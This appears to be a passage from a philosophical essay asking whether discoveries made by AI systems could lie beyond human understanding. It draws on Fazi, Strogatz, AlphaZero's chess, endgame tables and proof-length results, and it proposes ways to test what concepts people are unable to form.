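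Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares a problem permanently mysterious should show that no possible combination of tools would bring people closer to solving it. This is a fair demand to make of McGinn, but not of someone who only says that such problems may exist, because nobody can survey tools that don't exist yet. Boudry and colleagues concede this and add that some future theories might be too hard for anyone to grasp.

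Some tools extend what people can calculate much more than what they can understand. Riegler (1998) argues in *The end of science* that computers let scientists go beyond the limits of human reasoning through "externalized deductions". But if a computer carries out the entire deduction, the scientist may learn only the conclusion.

Fodor's book mentions George Miller's finding that people can repeat back only about seven unrelated items. A notebook can store thousands, but the person reading it can still think about only a few at once. A new concept helps by turning many items into one, as zugzwang does for a chess player. Tools probably help understanding most when they lead people to such concepts.

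Some explanations may have no such shortcut. If following one took 200 years, nobody with a normal lifespan could finish, even if a person with unlimited time could. Deutsch could reply that people may one day live longer or extend their brains. A participant in the online discussion accepts that a gradually improved version of themselves might eventually understand anything, but points out that this future self could not necessarily explain it to the present one. The argument may therefore hold for improved future people but not for anyone alive today.

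### Does a group understand what no member does?

Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle, but that the scientific community does. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considers it a prejudice to think that only individuals can understand.

Groups seem to understand some things by dividing the work. Suppose one biologist can show that a drug blocks a certain enzyme, and another can show that tumours grow more slowly without that enzyme. Neither could do the other's work, but either can explain in a sentence why the drug slows tumours, and knows whom to ask for details. The division works because each part of the explanation produces a short conclusion that the next person can use. It would not work if the drug's effect depended on thousands of interacting quantities and no part of the calculation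 produced a simple result.

A group's human members also have to do the understanding. If an AI system counted as a member, the group would "understand" everything the system knew as soon as it joined, even if the people had learned nothing. To find out what the people had learned, one would have to remove the system and give the remaining members a transfer test as a group, to see which questions they could still answer.

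### Fazi on machine abstractions

In *Beyond Human* (2020), the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues that deep neural networks form abstractions that are incommensurable with human ones, meaning the two have no common measure. One of her examples is a network that reads handwriting. A person recognises a zero by its oval shape, while the network detects complicated patterns of lighter and darker pixels, represented as tables of numbers. Fazi thinks that sharing an abstraction requires some common experience, and that people and machines have none.

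The term "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. In the 1960s the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the word to scientific theories whose terms have no exact equivalents in each other. Kuhn thought a historian could still understand an old theory by learning what its terms meant, even if no modern word translates them.

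Fazi adopts this distinction between translating a term and interpreting it. She therefore mainly claims that machine abstractions have no human equivalents, not that people could never form new concepts to make sense of them. Coining new words for machine concepts, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose, would be interpretation in Kuhn's sense. But Fazi ends more pessimistically, raising the possibility that people who examine a network's inner workings may find "nothing to translate" because no human representation of them was ever possible.

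The evidence from games counts against the strongest version of her view. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet McGrath and colleagues found many familiar chess concepts in its network. The match was imperfect, and a network may hold the same information as a person in a very different form. But AlphaZero and its human opponents share a board and a set of rules, so people can test an interpretation in play. Go professionals also learned the early 3-3 invasion from AI without sharing its experience.

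Fazi's argument also concerns how networks represent things, and people can often explain a discovery without knowing that. Her argument is strongest when the only evidence for a result is that the network produced it.

### Strogatz's age of answers without insight

In a December 2018 *New York Times* essay, the mathematician Steven Strogatz imagines AlphaInfinity, a successor to AlphaZero that can solve problems of every kind. At first it produces elegant proofs that show people why theorems are true, and science enters a new age of insight. As machines get faster, people can no longer keep up and come to treat AlphaInfinity as an oracle. Scientists can check its predictions against experiments, but they don't know why it is always right. Strogatz suggests that people might stop minding, since AlphaInfinity could cure their diseases and humans have managed without much insight for most of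 their history.

Strogatz's main reason is that human neurons are slow. Slowness alone would cause people to fall behind, but it wouldn't make any particular discovery impossible to understand. Suppose machines made 1,000 discoveries a year and people had time to learn 100 of them. After ten years, there would be 9,000 that nobody understood, even if a person could learn any one of them in a few months. People would then have to choose which discoveries were worth the effort.

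Elsewhere in the essay, Strogatz supposes that biology or physics contains patterns that only a far superior intelligence could predict, though he doesn't argue that such patterns exist. That would be a different kind of limit, one that a slower flow of discoveries would not remove.

He expected machines to explain their proofs beautifully at first and to produce proofs beyond human understanding later. That order has not held up well so far, because mathematicians have already complained that some AI-written proofs are very hard to follow.

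### How followable was AlphaZero's chess?

AlphaZero's games might seem to refute both Fazi and Strogatz. AlphaZero plays with the same pieces and the same aim as human players, and a strong player who replays its games can follow most of them. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles could often explain afterwards what a strange move was for. If greater ability mainly leads to better choices among plans that humans can understand, people may still be able to understand most of what even much stronger machines do.

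However, following a game is easier than understanding it. A reader can find every move sensible and still not know why the player rejected others that looked equally good. Before their lesson, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the puzzles. One incomprehensible move can also decide a game in which the other 50 are clear, so a reader who can follow most of a game may still not understand the move that mattered most.

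Endgame tables show that perfect play can be much harder to follow. In some positions the table gives a forced win that takes dozens of moves, and no player can say what most of them are for. The table is only a list of results, so it contains no deeper understanding that people lack. Unless somebody finds an idea that summarises the results, the only reason for a move is that every alternative takes longer or fails to win. Some of these results may have no short explanation for any mind, as the counting argument allows.

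Chess may also be an unusually easy case, because people invented its rules and have written about its ideas for centuries. A machine designing a city would have some reason to keep it comprehensible, since residents have to find their way around, but a molecule can cure a disease even if no one understands how it works.

### What could show that a discovery is beyond people?

Most claims that a discovery is beyond human understanding amount to claims that nobody understands it yet. Researchers can easily check whether anyone does by asking the relevant experts to explain the discovery and testing them on new cases. It is harder to judge whether people will ever understand it. Signs that they may include shorter versions of the explanation, specialists who can each explain a part, and students who learn it faster than their teachers did. If many able people worked on a discovery for decades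 without any such progress, a more lasting obstacle would become more likely.

To show that no single person can understand a discovery, someone would have to show that every adequate explanation is too long. Mathematicians can sometimes prove this for a particular system of reasoning. The pigeonhole principle says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that proofs of this principle in a simple logical system called resolution grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. With 101 pigeons and 100 holes, such a proof would be far too long for a person to read, even though anyone who can count can see at once that the principle is true.

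Such a result therefore establishes how long an explanation must be for someone who reasons in a certain way. A person with a different concept might need only a sentence. Practical evidence would be less conclusive but still useful. If a team could explain a discovery together, but every version that one person could understand left out something essential, that would suggest that groups can overcome a limit on what individuals can understand.

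The claim that people can't understand a discovery at all is the hardest to support. Fodor raised a version of this difficulty in *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, his London Review of Books article reviewing McGinn's essays. He asked how having no explanation of consciousness differs from having one that only God can understand. People can't tell the two apart as long as they are the most capable thinkers around.

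Capable AI systems could show whether people can't form a concept or just find the material long and complicated. People know that rats lack the concept of a prime number because people have the concept, so they can build mazes that differ only in the rule and see which ones rats learn. An AI system with a concept that people lacked could test people in a similar way, using equally long and complicated lessons, only some of which required the concept. Suppose people learned every lesson except those that required it, which they failed even with patient tutors, small steps and plenty of time. If AI systems of quite different designs also learned the concept from a few examples and then made correct predictions that people could check, this would be real evidence that people can't form it.

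Learning from only a few examples would suggest that the machines had learned a compact idea. If every machine needed an enormous table to match the result, there might be nothing to understand. The test still could not rule out that people were missing one prerequisite, like the gardener who had never considered a maximum temperature. Nobody has run an experiment like this. The grandmaster study was far less thorough, since each lesson consisted of four solved puzzles and the players could not ask questions.
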